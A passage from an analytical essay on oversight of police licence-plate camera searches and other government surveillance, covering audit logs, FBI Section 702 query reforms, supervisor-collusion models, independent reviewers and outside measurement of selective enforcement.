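But the evidence was often in the log for a long time before anyone acted. The Institute for Justice's database includes a Texas officer accused of more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew, and an Indiana deputy accused of more than 6,000. A former Georgia officer was arrested only in August 2026 for alleged misuse in 2024 and 2025.

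The database listed 197 incidents in early September 2026 and 279 in a later version. It is not a pure count of misuse, since it includes drivers whom police stopped because a camera misread a plate, and many of the officers have not been convicted of anything. Its short descriptions are more useful for showing how misuse comes to light:

- Internal audits exposed many of the cases, including those of two officers in Lynn, Massachusetts.
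- Reporters' questions or records requests preceded the department's action against at least six officers. In Pinellas County, Florida, journalists noticed odd patterns in the sheriff's audit data, and police later arrested a deputy accused of searching some 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.
- Colleagues in Chesterfield County, Virginia, reported an intelligence investigator.
- A former girlfriend's request for a protective order led to an investigation in New Bedford, Massachusetts.

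Nobody knows how many cases went undiscovered, so the database can't show what share of misuse is caught by audits. It suggests that departments will punish private misuse once they see it. Few officers want a colleague to stalk someone, and a chief who fires the culprit can present the department as trustworthy.

That changes when the culprit runs the department. The police chief of Creve Coeur, Illinois, resigned after allegedly using the cameras to monitor his ex-wife and telling other officers to track her. His deputy, who was also accused of stalking her, resigned too. A monthly audit would not have helped her if the chief was the one reviewing it.

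### Misuse that the unit approves of

Croft explains that Flock's self-audit tool compares each search with the agency's normal usage. An officer who looks up the same plate 165 times, as one in Deer Park, Texas, allegedly did, should stand out. But if a whole unit looks up climate protesters or farmers every week, those searches are the normal usage, and the tool has nothing unusual to flag.

EFF found searches of this kind by requesting the logs and looking for particular words. More than 80 agencies had used stereotyping terms for Romani people as a reason to search. The police department of Palos Heights, Illinois, had done so about two dozen times. It said the term did not reflect its values, but only after EFF asked. Among the 12 million searches, EFF also found hundreds connected with demonstrations, many of them against the Trump administration. Some of those searches may have concerned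 real crimes, but no one can tell from an entry that consists only of the word "protest".

Agencies have also used the cameras for routine purposes that no one on staff seems to have questioned. EFF reported in May 2026, for example, that agencies had used them to check job applicants.

These entries were often frank. People who think a search is proper, and work with others who agree, have no reason to disguise it. In 2025 a Texas sheriff's deputy searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who had allegedly had a medication abortion, and mentioned the abortion in the reason box. The Institute for Justice says the deputy searched at the request of her abusive partner, while the sheriff said his office was worried about her safety. According to the ACLU of Oregon, reporters who reviewed local copies of the logs found thousands of searches tagged "ICE", "immigration" or "deportee".

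Outsiders can therefore find shared misuse quite easily at first, perhaps more easily than stalking, but this may not last. Ban the Cams' *Surveillance Supporters Tout Police Audit Logs But They're Not an Effective Check* (2025) argues that each exposure gives officers an incentive to be more deceptive. After a scandal over searches logged as "immigration", an officer can enter "investigation" for the same kind of search, which makes the log look better.

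In a June 2026 audit, San Francisco police found that federal and out-of-state agencies had illegally searched the city's license-plate data 299 times over a year. California bars its police from sharing such data with out-of-state agencies. Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros (2026) report in *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* that the police chief said immigration agencies had not directly accessed the data, but it is unclear whether another agency passed it to them.

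This was an easier test of an internal audit than a search by the San Francisco police's own officers would have been, because the department had little reason to protect outsiders. It had more reason to keep quiet about its own mistakes. A larger breach became public through the press in 2025, when the San Francisco Standard reported that the department had let out-of-state agencies access the data 1.6 million times.

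*Renewed calls for city to remove license plate readers* (Letoi, 2026) reports that the San Diego police department itself used the readers in an internal investigation. The public learned of this in November 2026 from a newly released internal affairs report, and critics called on the city to suspend the cameras and audit their use. Whether this was misuse depends on the purposes the city had authorised. But a department that has decided to use its cameras this way is unlikely to flag the search in its own audit.

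### Evidence that required reasons change conduct

Officers may act differently if they have to explain their actions, even if nobody catches them in a lie. The best evidence is Jonathan Mummolo's *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (2018), which examines pedestrian stops in New York. Officers there had long justified stops mainly by ticking boxes such as "furtive movements" on a form. In March 2013 the department ordered them to write out their reasons in more detail for their supervisors.

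Mummolo compared stops just before and just after the order. The share of stops that produced evidence of the suspected crime rose immediately, which suggests that officers were no longer making many of the stops they would have struggled to justify. Officers Mummolo interviewed said they became more cautious because they took the order as a sign that managers would scrutinise them more closely.

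A class-action trial over the stops also began that month, and the number of stops had been falling since 2012. But those pressures built up gradually, while the success rate jumped when the order took effect. A more troubling possibility is that some officers kept making weak stops without reporting them, which would also raise the recorded success rate. Plate searches are less vulnerable to this because the software records them automatically.

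The officers said the explanation mattered because they expected a superior to read it and disapprove. The department was then defending its stops in federal court, so its managers had good reason to want fewer bad ones. An analyst whose chief would be pleased by a search of the mayor's rival doesn't have to worry about a superior's disapproval.

The FBI's searches under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act are a larger example. Section 702 lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, which inevitably includes messages to and from Americans. FBI staff may search the collection for an American only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

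They often broke that rule. An April 2022 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which the government released a year later, described more than 278,000 improper searches, most of them from 2020 and early 2021. Staff had looked up people suspected of taking part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers who review the FBI's searches had reported the violations to the court.

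The FBI changed its systems in 2021 and 2022:

- Staff now had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, whereas the software had previously included it by default.
- A lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more search terms.
- Before reading what a search for an American had found, staff had to write a reason specific to the case. Previously they could often use a prewritten one.
- Searches involving politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects needed approval from senior officials.

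The number of searches for Americans then fell steeply, according to the annual transparency reports of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| Year to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

The share of searches that broke the rules also fell, from 18% before the changes to 4% afterwards in samples checked by the FBI's own auditors. Later Justice Department reviews put the figure at about 2%. Even at that rate, about 2,400 of the searches made in 2022 would have been improper.

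Written reasons probably account for only a small part of the fall in volume. The new default setting must have removed many searches that staff never meant to make, and about 1.9 million searches in 2021 came from an effort to identify potential victims of foreign hackers. Written reasons are more likely to have lowered the error rate, though training improved at the same time. Many of the earlier violations came from staff who had misunderstood the rule, and a box that asks for a reason helps them by making them stop and think. There is less evidence that it restrains someone who understands the rule and wants to break it. In October 2022, after all these changes, an FBI employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the bureau about a police chief.

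People outside the FBI also read the reasons it recorded. In April 2024, Congress required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days, and a supervisor or lawyer to approve each one in advance. Reading every entry is realistic at 5,518 searches a year. It would be much harder in East Lansing, Michigan. East Lansing Info, a local news site, reported that one month's log of searches by agencies with access to the city's license plate data ran to more than 1,700 pages.

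A search log also records only what its designers chose to count as a search. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025 that one FBI tool had let staff filter Section 702 communications by participant without the system counting this as a search. The reported number of searches for 2024 may therefore be too low.

### A log for readers outside the department

If insiders don't want to read the log, or if they approve of what is in it, the log has to be designed for outsiders. Operators have to give reasons that an outsider can check, and outsiders have to be able to get the log.

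A case number is easier to check than a written reason. Audit reports and emails obtained by the Alexandria Times showed at least 56 searches of the Flock system in Alexandria, Virginia, that looked improper, mostly because they lacked a case number or an adequate explanation. The journalists could spot these gaps without guessing at the officers' motives.

*Ban the Cams* objects that officers can easily get round a case-number field, which is true if the field accepts any string of digits. Software could instead check each number against the department's case files and reject it unless the case was already open and the officer was assigned to it. Emergencies would need an exception that lets the officer search first and add the number within a day or so.

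Somebody must also check whether the case justifies the search, which a reviewer can do with a random sample. If the reviewer checks 2% of all searches, an officer who has made 100 unjustified ones has an 87% chance of having at least one of them picked (1 − 0.98^100). For an officer with only five, the chance is about 10%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch habitual misuse but will usually miss a single search for the mayor's rival, which might be the most damaging of all. It is better to check every search for elected officials, journalists and people involved in protests.

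A unit that shares the misusers' goal could also open a genuine case and overuse it. Analysts could investigate one broken window at the climate blockade and search 400 people under that case number, and every entry would pass the software's test. The reviewer should therefore count how many people the unit searched under each case number and compare the count with those for cases of similar seriousness, such as damage at the farmers' blockade.

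#### Copies the department does not control

The department shouldn't hold the only copy of the log, because it could delete, edit or withhold it. Flock's network created outside copies almost by accident. When an officer searches nationally, the search appears in the audit log of every department whose cameras it covers, so one search can leave thousands of copies. WDRB, a Kentucky television station, carried a report on a man whom Indiana police officers had looked up repeatedly. Journalists at InvestigateTV confirmed dozens of the searches using logs from departments in other states.

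Flock has since made those copies less useful. In December 2025 it removed officers' names, plate numbers and vehicle descriptions from the logs that other departments see, to protect officers and active investigations, according to a police reply quoted by HaveIBeenFlocked. As a result, other departments can no longer tell from their logs that one officer searched for one woman 300 times. The full record could instead go automatically to a body such as a state auditor or a court, provided that the department's leaders can't choose or remove the people who read it.

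Outside copies of search logs must also be kept for a long time. According to Flock's public page for Avon Lake, Ohio, access records will be stored indefinitely. Missouri's order requires agencies to delete records within 30 days unless they are tied to an active investigation. Quick deletion is sensible for records of ordinary drivers' movements, but a state that applied it to search logs would destroy evidence of misuse before most victims knew they had reason to complain.

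#### Publication

Publishing the log lets anyone review it, including people no official would have thought to appoint. H.C. van Pelt, who runs HaveIBeenFlocked, describes in *Sunlight for the Surveillers* how residents of Joplin, Missouri, found a suspected stalking case in logs on the site. They reported a pattern that police had missed in fourteen months of oversight, and the officer no longer works for the city. This is the campaigner's own account, but the reporters in Pinellas County found a similar pattern in much the same way.

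Publishing the full search logs would harm people the logs are supposed to protect. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that police departments released logs with unredacted plate numbers, exposing details of millions of searches and many active investigations. A suspect could learn that detectives were looking for him, or an abusive husband that police had searched for his wife's car. Flock responded by threatening the website that gathered the files and by limiting what the public can obtain.

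Removing the plate numbers altogether goes too far, because it hides repeated searches for the same person. The publisher could instead replace each plate with a random code and keep the key outside the police department. Readers would see, for example, that officer 17 had searched 300 times for car 4,052 under the same closed case, without learning whose car it was. The code has to be random because anyone could reverse a simple scrambling formula by trying every possible plate. Delaying publication by a few months would protect most investigations, and a judge could extend the delay for the rest.

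## Give review to people whom the operators' side did not choose

Some search logs are too sensitive to publish, and published ones appear months late, so most departments will also need an appointed reviewer. After a scandal, departments usually require another person to countersign each search, first a supervisor, then a compliance officer, then a deputy chief. If the police chief wants the mayor's rival followed and picked all three, they will all approve the search, and adding a fourth person picked by the chief won't help. An extra reviewer helps only if that person might object, which depends largely on who chooses them. A reviewer is independent if their appointment, pay and removal do not depend on the people being reviewed or on those people's side.

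### What it takes to make a supervisor report

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986), Tirole explains why a supervisor who sees everything may still be useless. He describes an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a principal wants it done well but cannot watch, and a supervisor watches and reports to the principal. In Tirole's example, a production engineer checks a sample of a worker's pieces and tells the firm how many are faulty.

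The worker loses money when the engineer reports faults, and so has a reason to reward the engineer for silence with favours the firm cannot see, called "hidden transfers". If the firm could see every payment between them, it could give the engineer a flat salary, because the engineer would gain nothing by lying. When favours are hidden, in the extreme case where the firm has no other information about quality, the engineer never reports a fault and the firm would do better not to hire one. Most of these favours are not money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told management little about their own shops.

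The principal therefore has to make an honest report worth more to the supervisor than the favours offered for silence. Suppose a city council wants a police sergeant to report improper camera searches, and an analyst has just made an improper search. A report would cost the analyst $10,000 in lost pay and prospects, so the analyst would do up to $10,000 worth of favours to avoid it, such as covering the sergeant's night shifts. The sergeant would rather have cash and values the favours at 60 cents on the dollar. Silence is then worth up to $6,000 to him, so the council has to offer more than that for a proven report.

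Tirole assumes that the supervisor cares only about income. Now suppose the sergeant also wants the mayor's rival followed, and would give up $8,000 to see it happen. The analyst no longer has to offer him anything, because he will turn down any bonus below $8,000. If the analyst offers the favours as well, the council has to beat $14,000. The sergeant reports only if

w > kT + B

where w is the bonus, T is what a report would cost the agent, k is the share of a favour's value that reaches the supervisor, and B is what the misuse itself is worth to the supervisor. In Tirole's model, B is zero.

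The difference matters because the usual precautions against corruption work by lowering k. Tirole argues that long relationships help people trade favours, and suggests this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and rotate civil servants between posts. If the council rotates its sergeants every month, the analyst has little time to return a favour, and k might fall to 0.1.

| Bonus the council has to beat | Neutral sergeant | Sergeant who wants the rival followed |
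|---|---|---|
| Permanent post (k = 0.6) | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| Monthly rotation (k = 0.1) | $1,000 | $9,000 |

Rotation makes a neutral sergeant cheap to keep honest, but one who wants the rival followed still costs $9,000, and a zealot might cost far more. A penalty can make up the difference. If an outsider rechecks one log in five and a sergeant caught hiding a search loses $50,000, hiding one costs him $10,000 on average. This works only if the outsider doesn't also want the rival followed. The council would save a good deal of money by appointing a sergeant who doesn't care about the rival.

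A sergeant can also avoid having any findings to hide by not opening the log. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to supervisors who take a payment to stop monitoring. A sergeant who shares the analyst's goal will stop monitoring without being paid.

Large bonuses for reports can also encourage false ones. In the 1986 version of the model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. A police sergeant can often do both, and a bonus of $9,000 per report would tempt him to find misuse in innocent searches. Paying reviewers for accuracy is safer.

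### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried this on a large scale with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

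The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
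- In the second year, the pool paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of their readings for airborne particles as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants under the new rules also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

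Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. Their false reports therefore seem to have come from how plants hired and paid them, not from a wish to protect polluters. In Tirole's terms, the experiment reduced the value of favours among people whose B was probably close to zero. It is good evidence that a city can make reviewers honest if they are merely dependent, but it provides little evidence about reviewers who approve of the misuse.

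Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one, though they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. False reporting also continued under the new rules, with auditors reporting 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

A state could apply the same design to police cameras. It could keep a roster of trained reviewers, assign them to cities by lot, pay them from a state fund and have a second reviewer re-examine a fifth of their files. Police chiefs then couldn't choose lenient reviewers. The second reviews would work best on factual questions, such as whether a case was open on the day of a search, because these have a right answer, as a pollution reading does. Two honest reviewers may still disagree about whether a broken window justified 400 searches.

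Somebody also has to act on the reports. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants, so plants had reason to fear an honest audit. An accurate report on the camera unit will change nothing if it goes to a chief who ordered the searches.

### Two confirmations from one unit

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second reviewer for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that finds a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

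The Act's preamble makes clear that legislators had errors in mind. The passage, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, justifies the check by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The check should not cause unnecessary delay, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two confirmations automatically.

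Two analysts at neighbouring desks could therefore satisfy Article 14(5). The second analyst may catch a mistaken match, but if the first searches for the mayor's rival, the match will be correct, and the first analyst will already have seen where the rival went.

Even if the second analyst had to approve the purpose of the search, two analysts might provide no more protection than one. Suppose each has a 30% chance of objecting to an improper search. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 51% (1 − 0.7²). If the same chief picked and trained them and they always answer alike, it stays at 30%. If both want the rival followed and each would object only 1% of the time, adding the second analyst raises the chance from 1% to 2% at most. Replacing that analyst with an outsider who would object 70% of the time raises it to about 70%.

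Article 14(5) exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-analyst requirement wherever that would be disproportionate under EU or national law. So a government can drop the second check in the agencies where a political search would be most useful to it.

### Reviewers with a reason to disagree

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, noted that the draft of Article 14(5) did not explain why biometric systems needed two overseers, and suggested reading the rule as a guard against people with bad incentives. The preamble to the final text gives a narrower reason, but Laux's reading points to a better design.

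Laux starts from an idea of the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can remove a government, for example, and courts can overrule it. Applied to the oversight of AI, this gives six principles:

- Justification: an agency has to show that its overseers are fit for the task, ideally by testing them.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't come to depend on the organisations they audit.
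- Collective decisions: several people decide, in case one of them has harmful motives.
- Limited powers: no institution controls the whole process, and reviewers check one another.
- Accountability: people whom a decision affects can complain, appeal or sue.
- Transparency: outsiders can see how the oversight works.

These apply both to people who can change a decision before it takes effect, such as the camera analyst, and to auditors who correct it afterwards. They are sensible, but an agency could adopt most of them without solving the problem of shared goals. Rotation ends a friendship between auditor and analyst, but the next auditor may want the same rival followed. Collective decisions help only if the members of the group differ. Laux takes the principle of collective decisions from the criminologist John Braithwaite, who gives the example of a jury of twelve, but a jury would not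 protect the defendant if the prosecutor picked all its members.

American election offices go further and assume that every reviewer has a side. New York's constitution requires the two largest parties to have equal representation on the boards that register voters and count votes. In Colorado, when an election judge thinks the signature on a postal ballot does not match the one on file, two other judges, from different parties, compare the two. Officials can set the ballot aside only if both judges agree that the signatures differ, so a partisan who wants to throw out the other side's ballots needs help from someone on that side. If the judges do agree, the voter gets a chance to fix the problem.

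Nobody in this arrangement has to be neutral. Republican and Democratic election judges watch each other because each side would be hurt if the other cheated. Rules like these may partly explain why American election officials are even-handed, although the research on partisan clerks did not test that.

Reviewers from rival parties can't be relied on to check each other where the parties agree. Both parties may want to keep a third party off the ballot, and Democratic and Republican sheriffs treated immigration detainers alike. A Democrat and a Republican who both dislike climate protesters would make a poor pair to review searches of the road blockade. The council should choose reviewers whose interests conflict over the searches. A public defender's office is a good source because its lawyers regularly challenge the police on behalf of whoever has been arrested, whether a climate protester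 or a farmer.

### Asking a judge first

Police in many countries already need a judge's permission for intrusive searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve the most intrusive surveillance by the country's intelligence agencies, an arrangement known as the "double lock". The commissioner must have held high judicial office. The EU's AI Act will allow targeted face searches of recorded footage with permission from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review.

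A judge has advantages over a second analyst. The police chief did not appoint the judge and cannot transfer one who says no. The chief also has to give a reason in a written application, which could later be used as evidence that the chief lied.

A judge's review is limited because the judge usually hears only from the police. Between 1979 and 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of almost 34,000 applications. The court was less passive than this suggests, because the government often amended or withdrew an application after the court's lawyers raised doubts. But the court depended on the government for the facts.

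In 2016 and 2017 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four FBI applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported in 2019 that the applications contained 17 significant errors or omissions, including the omission of evidence in Page's favour. Horowitz found no evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the wider investigation, but he received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page.

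The judges in the Page case had no known wish to see him monitored, but they approved it four times. They lacked information that an inspector with access to the FBI's files supplied too late. A judge who approves camera searches therefore needs someone to argue the other side, at least when the target is a politician, a journalist or a protester. Since 2015, the surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers for this purpose in important cases. A city could ask the public defender's office to do the same for camera searches.

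### An investigator outside the force

Northern Ireland is a hard test of outside review because its police came overwhelmingly from one side of a violent conflict. In the late 1990s, about 8% of Royal Ulster Constabulary officers were Catholic, compared with more than 40% of the population. Few Catholics trusted officers to investigate their colleagues. The Police Ombudsman, which opened in 2000, took over all complaints against the police.

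The ombudsman employs investigators who do not belong to the force but can arrest officers, search premises and seize files. The chief constable has to refer any death that may have resulted from an officer's conduct, and the ombudsman can also open an investigation without a complaint. Prosecutors still decide on criminal charges. The ombudsman serves a single seven-year term, so does not need to seek reappointment.

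These powers gave the office access to secrets that no complainant could have obtained. In 2007 the first ombudsman, Nuala O'Loan, reported that officers in the police's intelligence branch had protected informers in a loyalist paramilitary gang, although intelligence linked the informers to at least ten murders. Officers had also created false notes and failed to keep records. A whole unit can come to accept this sort of misuse, and the unit's own supervisors had not stopped it.

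An outside reviewer can weaken without losing any legal powers, as the office later did. In 2011, the official inspectorate for criminal justice found that the office's operational independence had declined and that staff had altered reports on historical cases before publication. The second ombudsman, Al Hutchinson, left early, in January 2012.

Reviewers can be put under surveillance too. In 2018 the chief constable authorised a covert operation to find out whether an official in the ombudsman's office had leaked documents to two journalists. In December 2024 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a UK court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled the authorisation unlawful. People who review searches of a city's cameras drive past those cameras themselves, so a second outside body should receive an automatic alert whenever an analyst looks up a reviewer.

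### Reviewers whom a president can dismiss

An independent reviewer has to survive a report that embarrasses the people in power. The table shows how much the legal protection varies.

| Reviewer | Who appoints | Term | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US departmental inspector general | President, with the Senate's consent | None fixed | President, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons |
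| Member of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | President, with the Senate's consent | Six years | The statute doesn't say |
| US comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office | President, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission suggests names | 15 years, once only | Congress, by impeachment or a joint resolution |
| UK judicial commissioner | Prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister | Three years, renewable | Both houses of Parliament, with a few exceptions |

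In 2025, the Trump administration tested the protections in the first two rows. On 24 January it sent dismissal emails to about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside federal departments. Congress had strengthened the law in 2022 to require "detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general, but the administration cited only changing priorities in its emails.

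Days later, the White House removed all three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and had been studying face recognition at airports. Congress had built a form of rival-party review into the board by allowing no more than three of its five members to belong to one party. The removals left the board with one Republican member and no quorum.

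Federal agencies also cut or closed internal review offices. In March the Department of Homeland Security cut nearly all the staff of its civil rights office and its ombudsman's offices for immigration detention and immigration services. A spokeswoman called the offices "internal adversaries that slow down operations". In May, the New York Times reported that the FBI had closed its Office of Internal Auditing, whose staff had measured how often searches of Section 702 data broke the rules, and had moved the work to another division.

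The courts gave the dismissed officials little practical help that year. In a suit by eight inspectors general, Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September that the president had plainly broken the law. She did not reinstate them, because he could have given Congress 30 days' notice and dismissed them again. Two former members of the privacy board won a reinstatement order in May, but an appeals court suspended it that summer. After advocacy groups sued over the Homeland Security offices, the department said it would continue the work required by statute, with far fewer people.

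Congress reacted mainly with letters. Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the president within days for the reasons the law required. Congress had more effect in a later dispute over funding. In October 2025, the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general across the government, and several of their websites went offline. The office released part of the money after Grassley and another Republican senator, Susan Collins, objected.

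Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* observes that a Congress controlled by the president's opponents has more reason to investigate. Such a Congress can issue subpoenas, but a new law to protect reviewers would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The majority's interest may also fade once its own party wins the White House.

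### The case for presidential control

The administration bases its defence on Article II of the US Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president. On this view, everyone who exercises that power must answer to the president, because voters can't vote out an official but can punish the president for what the official does. A watchdog whom nobody can dismiss could pursue a grudge or obstruct a policy that voters chose. A spokesman for the budget office said in 2025 that inspectors general had themselves become partisan and corrupt.

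Presidents of both parties have acted on similar reasoning. Ronald Reagan dismissed all the sitting inspectors general on taking office in 1981, then rehired some of them. In 2009 Barack Obama removed Gerald Walpin, an inspector general who had investigated a political ally of Obama's, and the courts rejected Walpin's challenge. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It extended the principle to the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021, and Joe Biden replaced that agency's director, a Trump appointee, the same day.

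The argument is strongest for officials who make policy or can block it. It is weaker for an inspector general, who can read files, interview staff and publish findings, but cannot order a department to do anything. The president can ignore those findings, so dismissing the inspector general mainly keeps information from Congress and the public. They need that information to hold the president responsible for abuses such as a political search.

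Whichever view of the Constitution is right, a safeguard against misuse by the executive is fragile if it depends on someone the executive can dismiss. Forethought suggests that software should automatically flag suspicious uses of government AI to outside bodies, such as the surveillance court or congressional committees. It also suggests giving Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, more capacity to examine AI in national security. The companies that supply the AI are less able to monitor its use, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

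The same problem arises in a city when the mayor appoints the camera reviewer, although Article II does not apply there. It helps to give the reviewer a single fixed term and a budget set by formula, and to allow removal only by a supermajority of the council and only for stated causes. The reviewer should also publish a notice if anyone cuts off access to the logs. These protections do not bind a higher level of government. In 2024, for example, Florida barred its cities' civilian boards from investigating complaints against police officers.

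### Delay, secrecy and blocked work

Outside review slows the police down. They should not have to wait for a judge when a child has just disappeared, so any system of prior approval needs an emergency route with a review afterwards. The EU's 48-hour limit is one model. The reviewer should count how often each analyst uses that route, since a unit that wants to avoid questions may label ordinary cases as emergencies.

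Secrecy can prevent a reviewer from acting on concerns about a programme. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned in a secret briefing that the Bush administration was monitoring communications without warrants. He could not tell his staff or consult a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, explaining that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme, and kept a sealed copy of the letter. The public learned of the programme from the New York Times more than two years later. A reviewer of secret searches needs staff with security clearances and the right to take a dispute to court without the agency's permission.

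Outsiders also know less about the work. A public defender may not realise that burglars in the city have started to use rental vans, and so may mistake a sensible series of searches for harassment. Laux acknowledges that rotation makes this worse, because auditors leave as they become good at the job, and suggests requiring a minimum level of competence. Gujarat avoided much of the problem by using engineers who already measured pollution professionally. Retired detectives from other states could bring similar experience to reviewing camera searches, but they may sympathise with the police, so they would work best alongside a reviewer with a different background.

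Rival reviewers can block lawful work, by mistake or on purpose. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four votes to open an investigation and has often deadlocked along party lines, which may suit a party that expects to be investigated.

The number of objections needed to stop a search determines which mistakes are common. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly object to 3% of lawful searches, independently of each other. If one objection is enough, they will block about 59 of every 1,000 lawful searches. If both have to object, they will block about one, but a single reviewer who wants the mayor's rival followed can then let that search through. The city can avoid this choice by sending any search that either reviewer objects to to a judge the same day, with both reviewers' reasons attached.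 The judge would then see about 59 of every 1,000 lawful searches, plus any improper search that drew an objection.

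## Measure selective enforcement from outside the agency

A judge or an ombudsman can demand the camera unit's files, but a journalist, a defence lawyer or a researcher usually can't, and has to infer whether the unit treats people alike from whom it acts against. This is hard because each act of selective enforcement looks lawful on its own. Every climate protester the analysts looked up did block a road. The evidence of partiality is that the analysts didn't look up the farmers, and officials seldom leave a record when they don't act.

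Suppose a reporter learns that the unit searched for 60 climate protesters and 10 farmers. If 600 protesters and 100 farmers blocked roads, the unit searched for 10% of each group. If 100 of each did, it searched for 60% of the protesters and 10% of the farmers. To tell which is true, the reporter needs the denominator, which is the number of cases in which an official could have acted.

Researchers have found several ways to estimate the denominator or do without it, mostly to study race in American policing. The same methods work for political groups if an outsider can tell which group people belong to.

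### Population shares and hit rates

The simplest substitute for the missing denominator is the population. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) compares more than 60 million state patrol stops in 20 US states with the number of driving-age residents of each race. It also examines how often officers searched the drivers they stopped and how often those searches found drugs, weapons or other contraband. States recorded different data, so each row of the table covers a different set of states.

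| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops per resident, adjusted for age, sex, place and year (white = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Stops that led to a search | 2.0% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Searches that found contraband | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Estimated chance of contraband at which officers search | 20% | 16% | 14% |

On its own, the first row suggests bias against Black drivers but not Hispanic ones. That reading assumes that all groups drive the same amount and equally badly. It also depends on the adjustments. Within most places, police stopped Hispanic drivers about as often as white drivers. The figure fell to 0.7 only when Pierson and colleagues adjusted for other differences, mainly that Hispanic drivers are younger and police stop young drivers more.

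A count of people on the road is a better benchmark than a count of residents. *Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) uses phone location data to estimate who uses each road in Chicago. NBC Chicago reported that on a road where half the drivers are Black and half are white, Black drivers would make up about 70% of police stops but 54% of speed-camera tickets. A speed camera tickets anyone who drives past too fast, so differences in speeding probably don't explain most of the police figure. The camera figure is rough because the researchers had to infer each ticketed driver's race from the neighbourhood to which the ticket was mailed, according to UIC's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*.

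The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which needs no population figures. It compares hit rates, the share of searches that find something. Becker argued that if officers demand the same evidence before searching anyone, their searches should succeed equally often in every group. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence. By this test, police were biased against Hispanic drivers but not Black drivers, the reverse of what the population comparison suggests.

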